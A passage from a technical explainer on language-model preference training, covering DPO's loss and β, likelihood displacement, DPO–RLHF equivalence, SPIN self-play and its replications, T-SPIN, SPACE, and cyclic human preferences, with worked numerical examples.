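| B | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 1 |
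| C | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 2 |

The log-ratios of C and A differ by 2, the same as their rewards, so the policy implies that people prefer C to A 88% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't rule out any reward functions, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, but the best policy doesn't depend on it. Zeng and colleagues point out that fixing the score of one response makes the rest unique. DPO instead picks the version in which log Z is zero, which in the example gives the scores −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of the loss for full rankings, such as those InstructGPT's contractors produced.

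### The gradient and the role of β

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each step then moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(implicit reward of loser − implicit reward of winner) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)],

where ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket pushes the winner up and the loser down. The σ term is a weight. As in reward modelling, it is largest for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and it shrinks from its initial 0.5 as the winner pulls ahead.

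The weight also stops training from lowering the loser's log-probability indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's without the weight. Asked to summarize Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

In the RLHF objective, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the DPO loss, it sets how far apart the winner's and loser's log-ratios must be to match a given preference. If people prefer the winner 88% of the time, the log-ratios should differ by 2/β, which is 2 when β is 1 and 20 when β is 0.1. Over a 200-token response, a gap of 20 averages only 0.1 per token. The original experiments used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

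A smaller β can let the policy move further from the reference policy, but it can also have the opposite effect, because β multiplies the gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained at several values of β and one learning rate using plain gradient descent. At β = 0.0005 the model barely moved. The KL divergence from the reference policy reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. These β values are all far below the usual 0.1, and AdamW, the optimizer most developers use, partly hides the effect by rescaling gradients.

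The same work also warns that developers can't compare runs with different β by their losses, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the log-ratio gap. For example, a gap of 10 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 100 at β = 0.01 both give a loss of 0.31.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue the openings of film reviews with positive text. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled the pairs, so the group could measure both reward and KL divergence exactly. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. Since PPO and DPO have the same objective, this result reflects how well each run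 optimized it. The labels also lacked the noise of human judgement.

The second task was Reddit summarization, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time at PPO's best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). At high temperatures, PPO could do no better than the untrained model, while DPO's performance dropped much less. SFT on the winning summaries alone barely improved on the starting model.

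Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, though any two judges agreed on only 65% of these comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's beat them 26% of the time.

For dialogue, the group trained Pythia-2.8B on a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations. According to GPT-4, DPO's responses were better than the preferred responses in the dataset and about as good as the response a reward model scored highest out of 128 samples. The group did not compare DPO directly with PPO on this task. They tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia model.

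These 2023 results were good evidence that DPO could match PPO on small models with much less effort, but they could not show that it would match carefully tuned PPO on a large model.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

A DPO run needs two networks, the policy and the reference policy, and drops the separate reward model and value network that PPO uses. Because the reference policy and the dataset are fixed, developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once and then unload the reference network. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares this procedure to supervised learning. The policy generates no text during training, which removes the slowest part of PPO and the mismatch between the software used for generation and the software used for training.

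Like RLHF, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model and aims to maximize reward minus a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a fixed reference. If the preference labels are poor, DPO learns from them just as a reward model would.

Dropping the sampling also limits DPO to the responses in its dataset. PPO can use prompts that nobody has labelled, as it did in training on Reddit posts, because the reward model can score new responses to them. Ideally, the responses in DPO's dataset come from the SFT model. When they come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the winners, so that the reference policy resembles the source of the data. The original method doesn't sample new responses from the policy during training, but in iterative or online DPO, developers generate new pairs as training goes on.

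### Why the winner's probability can fall

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. It therefore allows both responses to become less likely, as long as the loser falls further. Suppose the dataset contains a single pair, in which C beats B, and β is 1. Here are three policies and their losses:

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
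| Log-ratios of +0.5 for C and −0.5 for B | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Log-ratios of −1 for C and −3 for B | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, yet 91% of its answers are A, the response people like least. At β = 0.1, the same loss of 0.13 would allow a log-ratio of −10 for the winner, which divides its probability by about 22,000.

A low loss doesn't mean training will reach such a policy. If each response had its own adjustable score, a step on this pair would raise C's score and lower B's by the same amount, so C's probability would rise. In a real network, responses share parameters, so a change meant for one response affects others.

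A toy model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a network represents each word by one number for how affirmative it is: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". A word's score is this number times an internal state that depends on the prompt. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5. Increasing the state by 0.5 raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5, lowers that of "No" by 0.5 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.75. If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, they become 0.24, 0.70 and 0.07. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but its own probability has fallen and that of "Yes" has risen.

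Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models. They call a fall in the winners' probability *likelihood displacement*, and credit Pal and colleagues (2024), among others, with having noticed it earlier. Their simplest tests used one prompt and one-word answers. After a round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO to prefer one word to another, and averaged the results over ten prompts:

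| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Included variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |

The second probability in each row is the lowest reached during training. The displacement in the last row is harmless because the model's answer still expresses agreement. Razin and colleagues call the other two catastrophic because probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. Earlier work had attributed the effect to long responses, competing training examples or the initial SFT. None of these is necessary, since the effect occurred with one-token responses and a single training example, and persisted when the group skipped SFT.

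The group then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the winner was a refusal. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because the training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. PPO would have sampled such answers during training, and an accurate reward model would have given them low scores. DPO computes its loss only on a fixed set of pairs, so the loss doesn't penalize harmful answers outside that set.

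*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also sharply lowered the probabilities of both winners and losers on test pairs, which weren't used in training. It identifies similarity between winner and loser as an important cause, which agrees with the toy model. When the network represents two responses in nearly the same way, the difference between those representations may have little to do with what makes the winner good.

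However, a preferred response's probability sometimes should fall. In the running example, B beats A 73% of the time, yet the exact solution lowers B's probability slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29, because C is better still. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO training step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. A response that wins most of its comparisons can therefore still lose probability if the policy implies an even higher chance of winning.

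Response probabilities can also be expected to fall for a mathematical reason. If developers sample responses from the reference policy, the average log-ratio over those responses is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever π differs from π_ref. A falling probability is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes, but it doesn't by itself show that training has failed.

The most common remedy, used by Pal and colleagues, is to add an SFT term to the loss that rewards the policy for keeping the winner probable. Razin and colleagues removed the pairs most likely to cause displacement. They scored each pair by how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses were, and discarded the pairs with the highest scores. In the refusal experiment, this preserved safety better than an SFT term did. Changing the shape of the loss isn't enough if it still depends only on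 the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. IPO, a variant of DPO with such a loss, showed the same displacement in the one-word tests. SPPO instead gives each response's log-ratio its own target.

### Does DPO match RLHF only when the reference policy is good?

A more fundamental objection concerns the derivation itself. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods share an objective only if the best RLHF policy gives every winner a higher probability than its loser. Whether it does depends on the reference policy. Taking the logarithm of the exact solution for a winner and a loser gives

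log [π*(y_w) / π*(y_l)] = log [π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] + (reward gap)/β.

If the reference policy strongly favors the loser and β is large, the right-hand side is negative. In the running example, the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.5 and C a probability of 0.2, so the first term is −0.92. With β = 4, the reward gap of 2 adds 0.5. The best policy therefore gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. It still answers A more often than C, although people prefer C to A 88% of the time.

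According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF part ways in such a case. RLHF stops at −0.42, while DPO keeps widening the gap in C's favor. This is easy to check. Imagine that 1,000 people compare C with A. Under the Bradley–Terry model about 881 choose C and 119 choose A, so the dataset contains pairs of both kinds. If u is C's log-ratio minus A's, the average DPO loss is

−0.881 × log σ(4u) − 0.119 × log σ(−4u).

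The loss is smallest when σ(4u) = 0.881, which means u = 0.5. Adding 0.5 to −0.92 gives −0.42, which is where RLHF stops. Increasing u further would raise the loss on the 119 pairs that A won by more than it would lower the loss on the other 881.

The two optima therefore coincide whatever the sign, given unlimited Bradley–Terry data, a sufficiently flexible policy and comparisons that link all the responses to a prompt. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the derivation's algebra holds regardless. They count only the pairs in which the preferred response won when proving that the condition is necessary, but use the full Bradley–Terry probabilities when proving that it is sufficient. DPO would widen the gap without limit if every label went to C, and it stops at the RLHF solution if the labels follow Bradley–Terry, however good or poor the reference policy is.

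The example also gives no reason to prefer RLHF to DPO, since both end up favoring A. As the same paper acknowledges, the KL penalty causes this, and developers can lower β or start from a better reference policy.

The argument is stronger for real datasets, where each pair usually has only one label. Without an opposing label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on the length of training and the learning rate as well as on people's preferences. A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem, so RLHF avoids it only to the extent that the reward model generalizes or its developers stop training early. Changing the loss can help. A variant called cDPO, which Kruzhilov lists, treats each label as wrong with some small probability. If that probability is 10%, the best scaled gap is 2.2 instead of infinity. IPO sets a fixed, finite target for the gap.

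Weak gradients are another difficulty. Yang and colleagues computed the difference between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities under Llama-3-8B-Instruct for a standard preference dataset, and found a standard deviation of 46.7. If the reference policy favors the loser by that amount and β = 0.1, the scaled gap is 4.7 by the time training has made the two responses equally likely. The pair's weight in the gradient has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.009, and its loss from 0.69 to 0.009. A loss this low can make the pair look learned, even though the policy does not yet favor the winner.

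In that dataset, 45.5% of pairs violated the paper's condition. This number probably overstates the problem, because longer responses have lower probabilities almost automatically. A reference policy can assign the loser a higher probability merely because the loser is shorter, and a model can write good answers without making every good long answer more probable than every bad short one. The reward scores behind the count are also hard to interpret. The average correction from the reward was 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means a reward gap of 0.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people would then prefer the winner only 50.5% of the time. Still, even a reward gap of 2 would give a correction of only 20, less than half the standard deviation.

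Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization (CPO), which requires a larger gap before the loss becomes small. The extra margin is

γ × [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)],

where γ sets its strength. For C and A with γ = 0.25 the margin is 1.75, and with β = 4 it moves the optimum from −0.42 to +0.02, just enough to favor C. For real responses, whose probabilities are astronomically small, the formula would give an astronomically large margin, so any working implementation has to rescale them.

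On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses, CPO scored 26.6% and DPO 25.1% after a correction for length. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. To test the theory, the group damaged the reference policy by training it on losing responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran both methods on the rest. With a newer judge, DPO scored between 15% and 17% on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO between 24% and 28%, down from the 34% CPO reached with an undamaged reference policy. Both methods also began training from the damaged model, so the test can't separate the effect of a bad reference from that of a bad starting point.

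Another test from the same paper counts against the proposed explanation. If the trouble came only from reference policies that favor the loser, treating those cases as ties should fix it. A version of DPO that did this scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, ten points below CPO with the same judge. Most of CPO's advantage over that version must therefore come from something other than removing the negative starting gaps, perhaps from requiring a wider gap on every pair.

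## How does SPIN learn from demonstrations by self-play?

DPO needs no reward model, but someone still has to label its preference pairs. Chen and colleagues wanted to improve an SFT model using only the demonstrations it had already been trained on, without new annotation, a reward model or a stronger model as a judge. They noticed that even after SFT, the model's answers to its own training prompts were worse than the demonstrations. For example, one prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no current data and describes buses as historically the most popular choice. The SFT model's answer was 55% driving, 23% public transport, 12% cycling and 10% walking, figures it may well have made up.

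SPIN turns this gap into training data. At the start of each round, the current model answers the prompts in the SFT dataset. SPIN then pairs each answer with the demonstration for the same prompt, treating the demonstration as the winner and the model's answer as the loser. The model trains on these pairs, and the next round begins with the updated model answering the prompts again.

Self-play comes from programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In Go, the rules determine the winner, and either copy of the program can win. SPIN always treats the demonstration as the winner, even when the model's answer is better.

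### From two players to one loss

Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game. The main player tries to tell demonstrations from the previous model's responses. It gives each response a score f(x, y) and learns by minimizing

− average of log σ(f(x, y) − f(x, y′)),

where y is the demonstration and y′ is a response from the previous round's policy, π_prev. This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, with demonstrations as the winners. Simply maximizing the average gap wouldn't work, because the main player could lower the scores of the model's responses forever.

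The opponent tries to write responses that the main player will take for demonstrations, without moving too far from the previous policy. It maximizes

average of f(x, y) over responses from π − λ × KL(π‖π_prev).

This is the RLHF objective with f as the reward and λ in place of β. (This λ is unrelated to the one in generalized advantage estimation.) Its solution therefore has the same form, with each probability under π_prev multiplied by exp(f/λ) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

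So far the game needs two networks. SPIN gets by with one by allowing only scores of the form

f(x, y) = λ × log [π(y|x) / π_prev(y|x)].

With this choice, exp(f/λ) is just π/π_prev, and multiplying it by π_prev gives π. The opponent's best policy is the very policy that defines the main player's scores, so training the main player also produces the next opponent. The two steps collapse into one loss:

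L_SPIN = − average of log σ(λ × log [π(y|x) / π_prev(y|x)] − λ × log [π(y′|x) / π_prev(y′|x)]).

SPIN's loss is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred answer, the model's own answer as the rejected answer, and the previous round's policy as the reference.

### Where the updates lead

Chen and colleagues prove that once the previous policy matches the distribution of the demonstrations, p, no other policy has a lower loss. Both responses in a pair then come from the same distribution, so every pair is equally likely to occur in either order. Favoring one response lowers the loss in one order but raises it at least as much in the other, so the average cannot fall below its starting value of 0.69. They also prove that if the previous policy does not match p, moving to p lowers the loss if λ is small enough.

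They also work out exactly where one round leads. In the running example, demonstrators give A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model gives them with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The demonstration is C and the model's answer A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The loss from these pairs is smallest when λ times the difference between the log-ratios of C and A equals log(25/4), or 1.83. Applying the same reasoning to every pair of responses gives

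π_new(y|x) ∝ π_prev(y|x) × [p(y|x) / π_prev(y|x)]^(1/λ),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. A response that demonstrators write more often than the model does becomes more likely, and λ controls by how much.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After one round, λ = 2 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| After one round, λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
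| After one round, λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| After one round, λ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With exact updates, each round multiplies the log-scale difference between the policy and the demonstrations by 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 1, the model matches the demonstrations after one round, and with λ = 2, each round halves the difference. Values below 1 overshoot. At λ = 0.5, the second round would return the model exactly to its starting policy, and training would alternate between the same two policies forever. Exact updates therefore converge only if λ is greater than 0.5.

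Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in their first three rounds and 5.0 in the fourth. At 0.1, exact updates would reverse the sign of every difference and make it nine times larger. Their model didn't diverge, presumably because two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the exact minimum. The theorem therefore shows where ideal training can stop, but it doesn't guarantee that a real run will get there.

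### Why might SPIN help where SFT stalls?

SFT has the same ideal optimum as SPIN, and the two methods start in the same direction. At the start of a SPIN round, each pair raises the score of the demonstrated answer and lowers that of the model's own. Averaged over all pairs in the example, and ignoring a constant factor, A's score falls by 0.3, B's doesn't change and C's rises by 0.3. The average SFT step is the same. With unlimited data, pushing down the model's own responses has no average effect at that point, so any advantage SPIN has over SFT must come from limited data or from later steps in the round.

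With only one demonstration per prompt, SFT keeps raising the probability of every token in it, including those the model would have written anyway. In SPIN, if the demonstration and the model's own response open with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, so only the tokens from the first difference onward contribute to the update. As in DPO, a pair also loses influence once the gap between its responses is wide, whereas SFT can continue until the model has memorized the demonstration. Both differences could plausibly explain an advantage for SPIN over SFT, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

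SPIN can also be explained as learning a hidden reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers the reward that would explain an expert's behavior and then trains a policy to maximize it. Zeng and colleagues show that SPIN is a simplified form of this, obtained by the same shortcut that turns RLHF into DPO. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) also finds that SPIN coincides with its method for learning an implicit reward from demonstrations.

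SFT never trains a model on its own mistakes, so one mistake can lead to more. Zeng and colleagues expect a learned reward to give better guidance in such cases. But they cite a newer analysis in which imitation does not get worse as responses get longer, provided that training minimizes the SFT loss exactly.

Reinforcement learning can also extract more from demonstrations. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a type of inverse reinforcement learning, so an SFT model already contains an implicit reward for every token. They recovered these rewards and used them for reinforcement learning. The resulting models consistently outperformed the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks.

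### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. They sampled 50,000 prompts from that set and ran four rounds of SPIN. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs.

The main measure was the average score on the six tests of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. These include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Another measure was MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a ten-point scale.

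| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | – |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |
| DPO instead of SPIN | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | – |
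| SPIN, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | – |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain on the leaderboard. Scores on two of the other four tests fell slightly. The gains also shrank each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and then 0.19. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was approaching its limit. But they had also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised λ fiftyfold for the last one, and both changes make updates smaller.

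Continued SFT did much worse than SPIN. In a separate run that started from Mistral-7B, second and third passes over the full dataset added less than one point. Training longer on the first round's pairs brought most of its improvement in the first two passes and never reached the level of round 2. But a new round changes both the model's responses and the reference policy, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

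The DPO model in the table started from the same SFT model and trained on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. SPIN scored higher by its second round without using any of those ratings. This is impressive for a method that uses only old data, but the comparison is not clean, because DPO had a single run on different prompts while SPIN had several rounds. The leaderboard tests also have fixed correct answers, whereas DPO trains a model to write responses that a judge prefers. Running DPO after SPIN added another 0.89 points, so the ratings evidently contained information that the demonstrations did not.

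The demonstrations in SPIN's experiments were UltraChat dialogues, which Chen and colleagues note came from OpenAI's Turbo models. The experiments therefore show a small model learning to write more like a stronger one, rather than improving by itself, and they leave open how well SPIN works with demonstrations written by people. Even so, Chen and colleagues call the data human-annotated and stress that SPIN needs no help from a more advanced model.

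### How SPIN differs from DPO

SPIN and DPO have similar losses, although Chen and colleagues call the two methods "fundamentally different". Zeng and colleagues describe a SPIN round as building a synthetic preference dataset and running DPO on it. The theory behind SPIN allows other losses, such as the hinge loss, but the experiments used the logistic loss, as DPO does.

DPO trains on actual comparisons between responses, while SPIN assumes that the demonstration is better than the model's own response. This assumption is reasonable only as long as the demonstrations are better than what the model writes.

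DPO can also finish in one pass over a fixed dataset, while SPIN needs new responses as the model improves, because the old ones no longer represent its current mistakes. SPIN replaces the reference policy whenever it generates new responses, so its KL penalty limits how far the model moves in one round, but not how far the final model can end up from the first one.

SPIN and DPO differ most in their goals. In the running example, the optimal DPO policy with β = 0.5 answers C 80% of the time because readers prefer C, while SPIN's target is 50% because that is how often demonstrators wrote it. Running SPIN with λ = 1 from the DPO policy would bring C back down to 50%.

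### The ceiling

Like SFT, SPIN is therefore limited by the quality of its demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest overcoming it by changing the target during training. That requires a way to recognize responses better than the demonstrations. SPIN has none, unlike self-rewarding models, which judge their own responses.

verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models, takes up this suggestion in its *Recipe* for SPIN. The model writes several responses to each mathematics problem, and a rule ranks them. The best and worst become the winner and the loser, so the comparison uses no demonstrations. The recipe describes this as online DPO, with the rule as the reward source and an option to update the reference policy from time to time. A model trained this way can in principle exceed the quality of any demonstration, but a good result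 is not evidence for SPIN as Chen and colleagues defined it.

### Do other groups get the same gains?

Three later papers reran SPIN as a baseline for their own methods. Zeng and colleagues compared it with inverse reinforcement learning that trains a separate reward model. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a variant called T-SPIN, and *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with another variant. The last two papers share a first author and several co-authors, so the reruns come from two separate groups.

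| Source | Starting model | Measure | Before SPIN | After each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | zephyr-7b-sft-full | Average of 6 tests | 58.14 | 60.80, 62.12, 62.97, 63.16 |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | zephyr-7b-sft-full | Average of 10 tests | 38.56 | 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92, 40.62 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | zephyr-7b-sft-full | Average of 10 tests, partly different | 44.88 | 46.69, 47.53, 48.25, 47.78, 47.26 |
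| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B, without SFT | Same 10 tests | 48.42 | 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61, 48.57 |
| Zeng and colleagues | mistral-7b-sft-beta | MT-Bench | 5.37 | 6.16, 3.29 |

The averages cover different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The first round raised the average in every run, but only barely for the model that had not gone through SFT. The steady improvement over four rounds did not replicate. All three five-round runs peaked in round 3, and in the run by Zeng and colleagues, the second round left the model far worse than before training. Overshooting from a small λ could produce such a collapse, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

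These runs differ somewhat from the original. For example, Wang, Sun and colleagues trained each round only on the newest responses, while Chen and colleagues also kept those from the previous round. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. Still, a developer who tries SPIN should expect most of the benefit early on and test the model after every round.

The re-runs also cast doubt on the claim that SFT stalls. When Wang, Sun and colleagues gave zephyr-7b-sft-full more SFT on the full 200,000 demonstrations, its average rose from 38.56 to 42.01, higher than SPIN's best round. With 50,000 demonstrations, the number SPIN used, SFT reached 40.65, about the same as SPIN's final 40.62. The GSM8K results are especially hard to reconcile with the original paper, where further SFT on the full dataset lowered the score by almost a point. In the re-runs, it raised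 the score from 25.85 to 42.25.

### The fading signal and T-SPIN

Both variants start from the same explanation of why later rounds would do harm. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is 0.69 for every policy. The two papers conclude that as the model catches up with the demonstrations, all policies come to have the same loss, which then no longer guides training.

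This is an overstatement, because a policy that matches the distribution of demonstrations doesn't reproduce each one. In the running example, its answer would still differ from the demonstration in 62% of pairs, and by the theorem of Chen and colleagues, it would then be optimal for the policy not to change. But the theorem relies on each pair being balanced by one with the same two answers in swapped roles. With only one pair per prompt, the swapped pair is missing, so training keeps separating the demonstration from an answer that may be just as good. As the real difference in quality shrinks, more of each update is noise.

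T-SPIN adds a third response to each prompt, y₀, which the initial model writes once before training begins. The loss becomes

− average of {log σ(α × log π(y|x) − α × log π(y′|x)) + w × log σ(α × log π(y′|x) − α × log π(y₀|x))}.

The first part favors the demonstration over the previous round's response. The second favors the previous round's response over the initial model's and has a small weight w. When the model nearly matches the demonstrations, its responses should still differ from the initial model's, so the second part still provides a signal. Wang, Sun and colleagues used α = 1 and w = 0.1, and left the second part out of the first round, when y′ and y₀ come from the same model.

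The loss also has no reference policy, unlike SPIN's. SPIN rewards a response for having become more likely since the last round, but the model generates responses according to their current probability. In SPIN's second round, the demonstration had the higher reward but the lower probability in nearly half of the pairs. Wang, Sun and colleagues regard this as a defect, but it is hard to say how serious it is, because even a model that matched the demonstrations perfectly would give the demonstration the lower probability in up to half of all pairs.

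Removing the reference policy also has a drawback, because training no longer leaves the policy unchanged once it matches the demonstrations. With α = 1, the policy that exactly minimizes the first part is proportional to p/π_prev. If π_prev already matched the demonstrations, the new policy would give A, B and C equal probabilities.

T-SPIN's average on the same ten tests rose in every round, from 38.56 to 39.75, 42.56, 42.79, 43.23 and finally 43.47. After two rounds with 50,000 demonstrations, it was slightly ahead of SFT with 200,000. Almost 90% of the total gain came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 25.85 to 40.67, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where it rose from 2.76 to 31.08.

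The group also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without y₀, the final average was 41.79 instead of 43.47. Scores dipped in the second round but, unlike SPIN's, didn't decline in later rounds, so SPIN's lack of a comparison with the initial model can't fully explain its later declines. Putting the reference policy back lowered the average in every round.

SPACE addresses a different weakness. Wang, Chen and colleagues observed that during SPIN training the demonstrations' log-ratios fell along with those of the model's own responses, only more slowly. This is the likelihood displacement seen in DPO, and it has the same cause: the loss depends only on the gap. SPACE instead treats each response separately and trains the model to classify it as a demonstration or its own work, an approach known as noise contrastive estimation. With equal numbers of both, the loss is

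− average of {log σ(log-ratio of y) + log σ(−log-ratio of y′)}.

In the running example, C makes up 50% of the demonstrations and 20% of the model's answers, so a randomly chosen C is a demonstration 71% of the time. The classifier gives this probability when C's log-ratio is 0.92, which raises the model's probability of answering C from 0.2 to 0.5, matching the demonstrations. Each log-ratio has its own target, and the paper proves that the loss is lowest when the policy matches the demonstrations, even if it already matched them in the previous round. In the experiments, SPACE improved in all five rounds with both starting models. With zephyr-7b-sft-full it finished at 49.00, compared with 48.25 for SPIN's best round, and with Mistral-7B it finished at 52.43, compared with 49.33.

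## What changes when preferences are not consistent enough for a score?

RLHF and DPO both give each response a single score, explicitly or implicitly, and no set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference requires a score gap of 2.2, so A would have to score 2.2 more than B, B 2.2 more than C, and C 2.2 more than A. Going once around the cycle leads back to the starting score, so the gaps must sum to zero, but here they sum to 6.6.

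If the dataset compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of 0.69 per comparison, whereas predicting the true probabilities would give 0.33. Because the scores are equal, changing the policy can't raise its reward, so RLHF keeps the reference policy's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C. Yet a policy that always answered C would beat this policy 58% of the time.

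Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the fitted scores also depend on which responses people compare. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, most comparisons involve A. A usually loses to C and beats B, so the best fit puts C on top, 0.17 above A and 0.84 above B. If the responses come from a policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for A, B and C, most comparisons involve C, and the best fit puts B on top. When preferences do follow Bradley–Terry, this problem disappears with enough data.

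A preference model avoids both problems because it takes the two responses together and estimates the 90% directly. It can still be inaccurate for pairs that are rare in its training data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one design, the General Preference Model, in which swapping the two responses reverses the sign of their comparison score. Such a score can represent a cycle. For example, if A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle, each response can beat the next one clockwise.

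### Do people's preferences form cycles?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people's choices can form consistent, predictable cycles under particular experimental conditions. A cycle can arise when people overlook small differences but not large ones. Suppose B is slightly more accurate than A but less clear, and C is slightly more accurate than B but less clear still. A reader might choose A over B and B over C for clarity, but choose C over A because the difference in accuracy is now large enough to notice.

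The evidence for such cycles within one person is disputed. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data and argue that unambiguous evidence is still lacking. One difficulty is that someone whose ranking changes from one trial to the next can produce a cycle without ever holding cyclic preferences.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of readers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox.

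Disagreement among readers with consistent rankings can't produce a cycle as strong as the one in the opening example, though. Each such reader agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three probabilities can sum to at most 2. In the example they sum to 2.7, so at least 70% of readers would have to be inconsistent themselves. For the Condorcet cycle, giving all responses equal scores raises the loss by only 0.06 per comparison.

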